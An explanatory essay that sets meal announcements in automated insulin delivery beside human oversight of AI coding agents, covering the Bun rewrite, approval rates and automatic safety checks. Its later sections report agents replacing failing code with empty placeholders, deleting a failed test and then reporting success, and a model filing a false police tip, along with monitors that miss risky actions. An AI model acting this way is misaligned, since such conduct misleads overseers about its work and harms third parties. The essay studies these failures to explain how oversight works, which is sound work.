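In a hybrid closed loop, the patient announces each meal, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate shortly before eating, and the system delivers a matching bolus. In a fully closed loop, the patient in principle does nothing. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) explains that specialists disagree about the term. Some use it for any system that works without meal announcements, even if the patient still has to report exercise, while others reserve it for systems with no human involvement or oversight. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet,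 an American pump maker, also uses it to mean that clinicians would no longer have to choose or adjust the settings. Most of the trials test only the weakest version, in which patients stop announcing meals.

### Insulin is slower than lunch

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags blood glucose by several minutes. Insulin adds a much longer lag because it has to be absorbed from under the skin into the blood. The effect of a meal can peak after about 40 minutes, while the effect of ordinary rapid-acting insulin peaks after roughly 75 minutes and continues for hours.

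A rough calculation suggests that the patient's speed matters little. Suppose the glucose level accumulates the effects of everything that raises or lowers it, which adds 90 degrees of phase lag, and insulin absorption behaves like two first-order lags of 75 minutes each. With a phase margin of 45 degrees, a controller that responded only in proportion to the glucose error would have a crossover frequency of about 0.0055 radians per minute, or one cycle every 19 hours. A person who took five minutes to notice and act on each change would add less than 2 degrees of lag.

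Real algorithms do much better than this because they also respond to how fast glucose is changing and track insulin that has yet to act. A patient could do the same with a good display and a calculator, but not every few minutes, day and night. This limit on attention is the main reason to automate the loop.

### A worked lunch

Suppose someone with a glucose of 110 mg/dL eats a lunch with 60 grams of carbohydrate. The meal alone would raise their glucose by 240 mg/dL, and 6 units of insulin would lower it by the same amount. In a simple model, their glucose t minutes after the first bite is

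glucose = 110 + 240 × [F(t / 40) − F((t − d) / 75)]

F(x) = 1 − (1 + x) · e^(−x)

Here d is the time of the dose relative to the first bite, and F is the share of the total effect that has already happened. F is zero until the meal or the dose begins. The table compares the effect of giving the same dose at one of three times.

| Minutes after first bite | Dose 15 minutes before | Dose at first bite | Dose 30 minutes after |
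|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 110 | 110 |
| 30 | 122 | 137 | 152 |
| 60 | 153 | 170 | 201 |
| 120 | 173 | 188 | 221 |
| 180 | 160 | 169 | 193 |
| 240 | 141 | 147 | 161 |

In the first case, the patient announced the meal before eating. In the last, the patient did not, and the algorithm needed half an hour of rising readings to detect the meal. Glucose then peaked at about 224 mg/dL instead of 173 and stayed above the target range for more than two and a half hours. The announcement is feedforward, like a driver's early view of a bend, and the head start is valuable because insulin acts slowly.

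A late controller can't safely catch up by giving more insulin. If it gave 9 units instead of 6 at 30 minutes, the peak would fall to about 200 mg/dL. But four hours after the meal, glucose would already be just below 70, with almost a quarter of the insulin still to act. The pump can stop the background flow but can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

A wrong announcement causes the same problem. If the patient announces 60 grams 15 minutes ahead and then eats only 30, glucose in this model drops below 70 after about two and a quarter hours. The extra 3 units might equal three hours of the pump's background delivery, so stopping that delivery helps only slowly. Announcing food and not eating it can be dangerous within hours, while forgetting an announcement leads to a few hours of high glucose, which matters mostly if it happens often.

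The model's peaks are close to those in a small 2018 experiment reported in *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm*. Adults ate lunches averaging 48 grams of carbohydrate, and their glucose peaked at an average of 180 mg/dL with a full bolus and 243 mg/dL without one.

### The same system with and without announcements

The most useful trials keep the pump and algorithm the same and change only what the patient does. The newest of these trials tested MiniMed Vivera, an algorithm that its maker designed to work without meal announcements. In the trial, 24 adults used it for three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing meals when they felt like it (Bellini 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*).

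*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) looked at single meals. Twenty adolescents aged 11 to 18 ate small breakfasts at home, each with about 30 grams of carbohydrate. They announced six of the breakfasts and left six unannounced, with the announced and unannounced phases in random order.

The longest comparison is CLOSE IT, which Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) report in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*. Seventy-three adults first used an open-source system for 12 weeks while announcing their meals. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 to stop announcing meals for another 12 weeks and 37 to continue.

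| Trial | Period measured | In range, announced | In range, unannounced | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivera (Bellini) | 3 weeks each | 82.3% | 73.8% | Below 54 mg/dL for 0.2–0.3% of the time in every phase |
| CRUMB (Lo Presti and colleagues) | 4 hours after breakfast | 82.9% | 66.8% | Below 70 mg/dL for 2.5% of the time if announced, 0.4% if not |
| CLOSE IT (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Last 2 weeks of 12 | 69% | 66% | No significant difference |

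Without announcements, the Vivera users lost 8.5 percentage points, or about two hours a day. The loss at breakfast was 16 points over four hours, or 39 minutes, so three such meals a day would also add up to about two hours. The adolescents' glucose peaked higher without announcements (226 mg/dL against 182), but it returned nearly to its starting level within four hours either way.

CLOSE IT found a much smaller loss, 2.2 points after adjustment for the first 12 weeks, with a confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7. The conference abstract, *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*, reports that the researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 7 points. That limit is generous, since an international consensus treats a change of 5 points as medically relevant. The average loss is therefore probably small, but the trial can't exclude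 a loss of an hour and a half a day.

The Vivera and CLOSE IT results may differ because their participants had different levels of glucose control. The Vivera users started with excellent control, spending about 83 percent of the time in range on their existing system. Their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months, averaged 6.9 percent. The CLOSE IT participants reached only about 70 percent of the time in range with announcements, so their time in range may have had less room to fall. This explanation is only plausible, because the algorithms also differed and the Vivera phases followed a fixed order.

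Algorithms can differ a lot in how well they handle unannounced meals. After unannounced breakfasts in the CRUMB study, glucose rose by an average of 56 mg/dL in two hours with one commercial pump and 87 mg/dL with the other. The adolescents used their own pumps, which came with different sensors, so the algorithm may not explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that a better algorithm can partly make up for a missing announcement.

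Participants in the CRUMB study also had more low glucose when they announced meals. Lal and colleagues report a similar result from a camp where 16 adolescents spent three days in each of three modes. The adolescents' glucose was below 54 mg/dL for 1.05 percent of the time when they entered exact carbohydrate counts and 0 percent when they announced nothing. Both studies were small, but the pattern makes sense, because an announcement makes the pump deliver a large dose before anyone can check that dose against the meal's effect.

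### When people forget, or answer late

These trials mostly compare making no announcements with making them fairly conscientiously. *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* looked at what 60 children aged 6 to 12 and their families did in daily life, over more than 6,800 days. The children first used a pump with a glucose sensor but no automatic control, and later a hybrid closed loop.

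| Meal boluses missed that day | In range, no automatic control | In range, hybrid closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 67% |
| One | 49.5% | 64.5% |
| Two or more | 45% | 62% |

The hybrid loop made a missed bolus less harmful. A child who missed two on the automated system still did better than one who missed none without it. But the share of days with at least one missed bolus rose from 12 percent to 22 percent after 72 weeks of automation. Drivers in the Leeds simulator similarly paid less attention to the road as automation did more of the driving. The children were also growing older and probably eating more often without a parent, so automation may not explain the whole rise.

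Late announcements lose much of their value too. *Optimal Prandial Timing of Insulin Bolus in Youths with Type 1 Diabetes* includes a survey of 3,608 American patients under 18, from 2010 to 2012. Only 21 percent usually took insulin several minutes before eating, 44 percent took it as they started, and 34 percent took it during or after the meal. In the worked example, announcing lunch after a half-hour meal gives no better result than letting the algorithm detect the meal without an announcement.

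Announcing a meal matters most when the meal is large. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* simulated an unannounced 90-gram meal, which reduced time in range from 77.6 to 63.8 percent and raised peak glucose to 324 mg/dL. Time below range also rose, from 3.8 to 6.9 percent. The controller gave too little insulin at first and too much later.

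#### How much does the patient have to say?

Counting carbohydrates is tedious and people often get it wrong, so several systems require less detail. With the iLet pump, for example, the user only enters whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller for that time of day. A choice between three sizes carries at most 1.6 bits of information, but it still signals to the pump that food is coming.

*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a randomised trial in which adolescents who chose between three fixed amounts of carbohydrate spent 73.5 percent of the time in range, compared with 80.3 percent for those who counted carbohydrates. In another trial, which Thabit, Lim and colleagues (2025) cite in *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, simplified announcements worked about as well as counting. The size of the meal therefore matters to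 some degree, but a rough estimate at the right time probably provides much of the benefit.

A machine might supply the same information. In a clinic study, Medtronic has tested an app that detects eating from hand gestures and gives small doses in response (*Evaluation of Meal Gesture Dosing in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva). In the worked example, a full dose at the first bite lowers the peak to 189 mg/dL, which recovers about two thirds of the benefit of announcing 15 minutes ahead. But a gesture sensor would still have to estimate the meal's size.

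### Faster insulin and added drugs

Faster insulin shortens the delay that makes unannounced meals difficult. If its effect in the worked example peaked at 55 minutes instead of 75, glucose would peak at about 197 mg/dL instead of 224 after the unannounced lunch, and at about 133 instead of 173 after the lunch announced 15 minutes ahead. Announcing the meal would still help at least as much as before, but it would be easier to give up because glucose would peak lower without it.

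The faster insulins now available have produced modest gains. Thabit and colleagues had 18 adults eat a lunch containing 60 grams of carbohydrate without a bolus, once using standard insulin and once using an ultra-rapid version. Among the 17 with usable data, time in range over eight hours was 49 percent with the faster insulin and 40 percent with the standard one. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the two insulins worked equally well. Even with the faster insulin, glucose was above range for 77 percent of the four hours after lunch.

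In an extension of CLOSE IT, *Insulin aspart compared with faster aspart*, 20 adults who had stopped announcing meals switched to a faster insulin for four weeks. Their time in range rose from 65 to 68 percent, which was again just short of statistical significance. All of them used the faster insulin second, so growing experience with the system could explain some of the change.

Other drugs change different parts of the loop. Pramlintide and GLP-1 drugs slow the emptying of the stomach, which gives insulin more time to act. If a drug delayed the meal's strongest effect from 40 to 60 minutes in the worked example, the algorithm would detect the meal 15 minutes later, but the peak would still fall from 224 to about 190 mg/dL. SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys remove glucose without insulin. Glucagon raises glucose, so a pump that carries both insulin and glucagon can correct in either direction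 and can give insulin more aggressively.

Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that GLP-1 drugs can upset the stomach and gut. SGLT2 inhibitors raise the risk of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, so sensors that measure both glucose and ketones may renew interest in these drugs. Adding a second hormone requires a more complicated pump.

### Who should keep announcing meals?

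People who want to remove the announcement argue that it is a chore patients have to repeat several times a day for life, and that patients forget it and tire of it. A system without announcements should therefore be compared with what patients actually do. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* summarises a randomised trial from December 2025 that compared such a system with participants' usual care. People aged 14 to 60 used the system for 12 days, the first five under supervision. Time in range improved by 6 points on average, and by about 13 points for those whose HbA1c had been above 8 percent. Some participants' usual care was a pump without automation, so not all of this gain came from dropping announcements.

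The case for removing the patient's input also seems strong for some people with type 2 diabetes, who often still make some insulin. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis, with an average age of 68. Their glucose was in range 53 percent of the time with a fully closed loop and 38 percent with conventional treatment, and most said they spent less time managing their diabetes. Although 53 percent would be disappointing for a younger, healthier patient, it can be a large improvement for someone on dialysis.

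The Vivera results offer one argument for keeping the meal announcement. A patient who reliably counts carbohydrates and doses before eating spends about two hours less in range each day after stopping. Some people also value the control. Participants in the 12-day trial reported benefits, but some reported less control and flexibility and a lower quality of life.

A system that can manage without meal announcements can still accept them, so the choice is less stark than the two positions suggest. When Vivera users announced meals at will, their glucose was in range 76.7 percent of the time, about a third of the way from the result with no announcements to the result with full announcements. Patients could announce a large restaurant meal, for example, and ignore a snack. This works only if the algorithm doesn't come to depend on the patient's habits. Lal and colleagues point out that the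 open-source systems don't adapt to announcements, so users can change their approach from one meal to the next. An algorithm that had adapted to announcements could respond too weakly when they stopped, like the drivers who steered worse after their guidance motor switched off.

Exercise is harder to leave to the machine. It can lower glucose sharply while insulin from the last meal is still active, and a pump that carries only insulin can respond only by stopping delivery. In the supervised part of the 12-day trial, 16 of 82 exercise sessions were interrupted for low glucose that needed treatment with sugar. An early warning from the patient would let the system cut insulin beforehand. Lal and colleagues warn that patients who no longer announce meals may find it harder to remember to announce exercise, because it happens less often.

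Breakthrough T1D, a charity that funds diabetes research, published standards in October 2026 for fully closed systems, which Isaacs reports must work without mandatory announcements of meals or activity. Systems in the lowest class must keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half of the time, which corresponds to roughly 70 percent of the time in the usual range. Trials must also show that patients who were struggling feel less distress and that those who were coping well don't get worse. Brynn Marks, the first author, says the aim is to take the burden off patients. HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) adds that the standards recognise some patients may still want to dose for meals.

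According to Lal and colleagues, only open-source systems gave patients this choice outside trials as of January 2026. Insulet plans to apply in 2027 for US clearance of its fully closed system for type 2 diabetes. The *AIDANET At Home Study*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva and now enrolling, will compare one algorithm in fully closed, hybrid and mixed modes in people with type 1 diabetes. The mixed mode should show how much of the benefit remains when patients announce only some of their meals.

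## AI software agents: approving each step or supervising the result

When a patient announces a meal, the insulin pump gets information that its sensor can't yet provide. AI software agents depend on people even more, because a person's words are often the only statement of what the agent should achieve. Such an agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use websites, and it works until it judges the task finished. Most of the evidence on overseeing agents comes from programming, where an agent writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again.

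### Four loops and a machine that can wait

An agent's work has nested loops too. The time scales below are rough estimates.

| Loop | What it compares | Time scale | Who usually closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A command's output with what the agent expected | Seconds | Agent |
| Testing | The program's behaviour with a set of written checks | Minutes | Agent, using test software |
| Review | The finished changes with what the person meant | Hours | Person, sometimes helped by other agents |
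| Goal | The product with what its users need | Days or longer | Person |

AI software agents seem to fit the nested scheme well, but the bandwidth argument doesn't carry over to them directly. A helicopter keeps moving while its pilot thinks, so delay makes the loop unstable. An agent that asks permission to run a command stops until it gets an answer. If the answer takes ten minutes, the files are usually unchanged, so the delay slows the agent without making it unstable. This may not hold if someone else is changing the files or the agent is working on a live system.

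The limit on human attention applies here too, as it did for insulin. Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds to prepare each command and a person takes 20 seconds to read it properly. The agent then works at a third of its full speed, and the person spends two thirds of the time reading. Approving every command from 64 agents at this pace would keep about 43 people busy. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* also describes command-by-command review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells an automatic alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

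### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running on Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At the busiest point, about 64 agents were running. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun, so his account isn't independent, though he is frank about what went wrong.

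The old program had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, or about 49,000 for each of the 11 days. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day, keeping up would take about 15 reviewers. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 29. The reading speed is an assumption, but even at twice that speed, the finished change would take about 14.

One person would need about 2,500 hours, or 315 working days, to read every line of the result. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand, which is about 750 working days combined. Reading it all would therefore have taken over 40 percent as much human time as translating by hand.

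Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old, but he put most of his effort into the process. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote this up as a guide, Sumner read it over, and the agents tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Then, for each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for errors in it. Sumner monitored their output for most of the 11 days and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Sheridan's supervisor, who plans, teaches, monitors and intervenes, works in much the same way.

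Existing tests did most of the checking of Bun's behaviour. They didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. In two days the agents cut the number of test files with failures from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he made sure the tests were really running.

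Several things still went wrong. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing the same files began to interfere with each other, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. Later, the tests filled the machine's disk and crashed it several times. After the merge, the team found and fixed 19 regressions, or things that had worked before the change but no longer did.

Two of the regressions, both missed by the tests, differ in how easily a human reader could have caught them. In one, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version it builds for users. The equivalent check in Zig looks almost the same but always runs, so a person comparing the two passages could easily have missed the difference. In the other, the agents had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from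 8.4 million to 270,272. A comment beside the value marked it as a stand-in, so a careful reader would probably have caught it.

### What people approve, and when they interrupt

Few people run 64 agents, but many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also move from approving steps to supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of the tool from late 2025 to early 2026, when it asked permission for each action by default.

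| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months before. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, with experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when it needs redirecting. That is plausible, but people who have used a tool for hundreds of sessions are also those who liked it enough to stay. The figures also don't show whether these users interrupted at the right moments.

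People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. This is roughly what to expect if people have limited attention, because complex tasks have more steps. But human involvement might be most useful on those tasks.

Later figures suggest that users give most approvals little thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

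Approving commands is only a small part of what a supervisor can do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed it afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so these habits may not be typical.

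### Does approving each step catch errors?

In the largest experiment on this question, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

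An automatic check, in which a model examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six commands that the check would have allowed. Requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would therefore have stopped six more commands, 943 in total, but would have interrupted the person every time.

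The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also designed the experiment and sells the check. But the testers caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, so developers could catch three times as many and still miss most of them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the check still let 11 percent through.

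The check may also do worse when the danger is less obvious. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check missed 81 percent of the risky actions in a stress test on 128 ambiguous requests.

Reviewing finished work has its own risk, because people can miss defects and still feel confident. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Although the experimenters had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, the programmers fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of the 71 usable results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

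Time spent on a task was a much better indicator of success than confidence was. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself, so making people wait longer might not help. Advanced programmers also resolved more of the defects than beginners, 57 percent compared with 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents made no clear difference.

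A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, and 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit the older finding that people monitor poorly when nothing seems to be wrong.

Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser and logs its actions. In the first study, one person ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items in the shopping basket, and the person believed it, but the basket contained only two. An agent's own log is a poor sensor because the agent can record a mistake as a success.

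In the third study, a new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Some people in these studies accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable, so approving each step can make a bad result more convincing.

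### A set point and an instruction

An autopilot set to hold 35,000 feet can measure how far the aircraft is from that altitude. The pilot can choose the wrong altitude, but the setting is unambiguous. An instruction in words to a software agent may leave out something the person thought was obvious, so the agent can follow the instruction without doing what the person meant.

This happened during the Bun rewrite. At one stage, about 16,000 errors were stopping the new code from compiling into a program that can run. Sumner wanted the agents to repair the code, but they began replacing the functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which do compile. The measured error fell while the program lost functions it needed. Sumner changed the reviewing agents' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

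A faster inner loop makes this kind of mistake worse. In an aircraft, a fast inner loop helps the pilot because the machine quickly does what the pilot asks. But when an agent has the wrong target, the amount of wrong work is its speed multiplied by the time until someone notices. The Bun agents averaged 3,800 lines of finished code an hour. If they had worked in the wrong direction for eight hours while the supervisor slept, they would have produced about 30,000 lines, which would take more than 75 hours to read.

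The comparison with aircraft is too pessimistic in one respect, because a programmer can often discard those 30,000 lines and return to yesterday's version, losing a night and the computing time used. A control engineer has to prevent deviations because nobody can undo an aircraft's movements.

Bun was also an unusually favourable case. The old program already did almost everything the new one was supposed to do, so the agents could compare the two and run the same tests on both. The old program's behaviour was close to a set point. A new feature has no such reference, so somebody has to decide what it should do before anyone can test it.

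People seem to correct the target more readily than the individual steps. They reject plans 13 times as often as commands, and the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32 percent, is to supply missing technical context or a correction. A person may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. The agent can't discover that preference by running tests, so the rejection still adds useful information to the outer loop.

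Agents can ask for that information too. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. A third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. These questions help when the agent recognises that an instruction is unclear, but an agent that has confidently misunderstood won't ask, just as a robotaxi won't ask about a road closure it doesn't recognise.

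### When nobody notices for weeks

If nobody approves an agent's actions in advance, the speed of the outer loop depends on how soon someone reviews them. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

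The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell the police, so noticing it took at most 81 days. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the police were told, describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Even so, an agent can fill in a form in seconds, and the people affected may be unable to correct the result for weeks.

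Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a longer delay, in which the company found a January incident only after discovering in August that an earlier search had missed some records. It then ran an automated search of about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. At one minute each, a person would need more than 75 working years to read the flagged records. People can't run this outer loop by reading everything, any more than Sumner could, so they have to rely on automated searches to select what they read.

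### Which steps deserve a person's attention?

**Better automatic tests** give the agent something closer to a set point. They run in minutes and can reject thousands of bad changes before a person sees them, but they check only what someone thought to write down. The 19 regressions in Bun got past its tests, and some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

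An agent that can change the tests can change the standard its work is judged by. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2 percent. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Tests are much more useful if someone other than the agent writes them and the agent can't alter them. Bun's tests met the first condition, and Sumner reports that the agents didn't delete or skip any.

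**Limits on irreversible actions** don't depend on anyone paying attention. An agent without the password to a live database can't delete its contents, however badly it misreads an instruction. For the same reason, Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. Sumner needed what he called "stronger isolation than 'please'" after the tests overloaded his machine, so he had the operating system limit their memory and processing power.

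Limiting an agent's access also prevents some useful work, such as updating a live website. Limits therefore work best for the many tasks that an agent can do on a copy, with a person or a separate check controlling the move from the copy to the original.

**Approval reserved for consequential steps** covers the remaining actions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a person had to approve only those, a job with 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests. The estimate comes from a model that classified each action without access to the customer's whole system, so the true share could be quite different. An action can also be reversible for the agent's owner but not for somebody else. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but anyone who saw a published password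 will still know it.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. The check lets safe actions through, blocks risky ones, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

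Cutting the number of requests won't by itself make people good at judging them. Even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired, the paid testers refused only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. Someone who sees eight requests in 1,000 actions has time to check each one, but may have followed little of the work that led to it. To judge a request, they need to know what the command will change, whether anyone can undo it and which part of the original instruction it serves.
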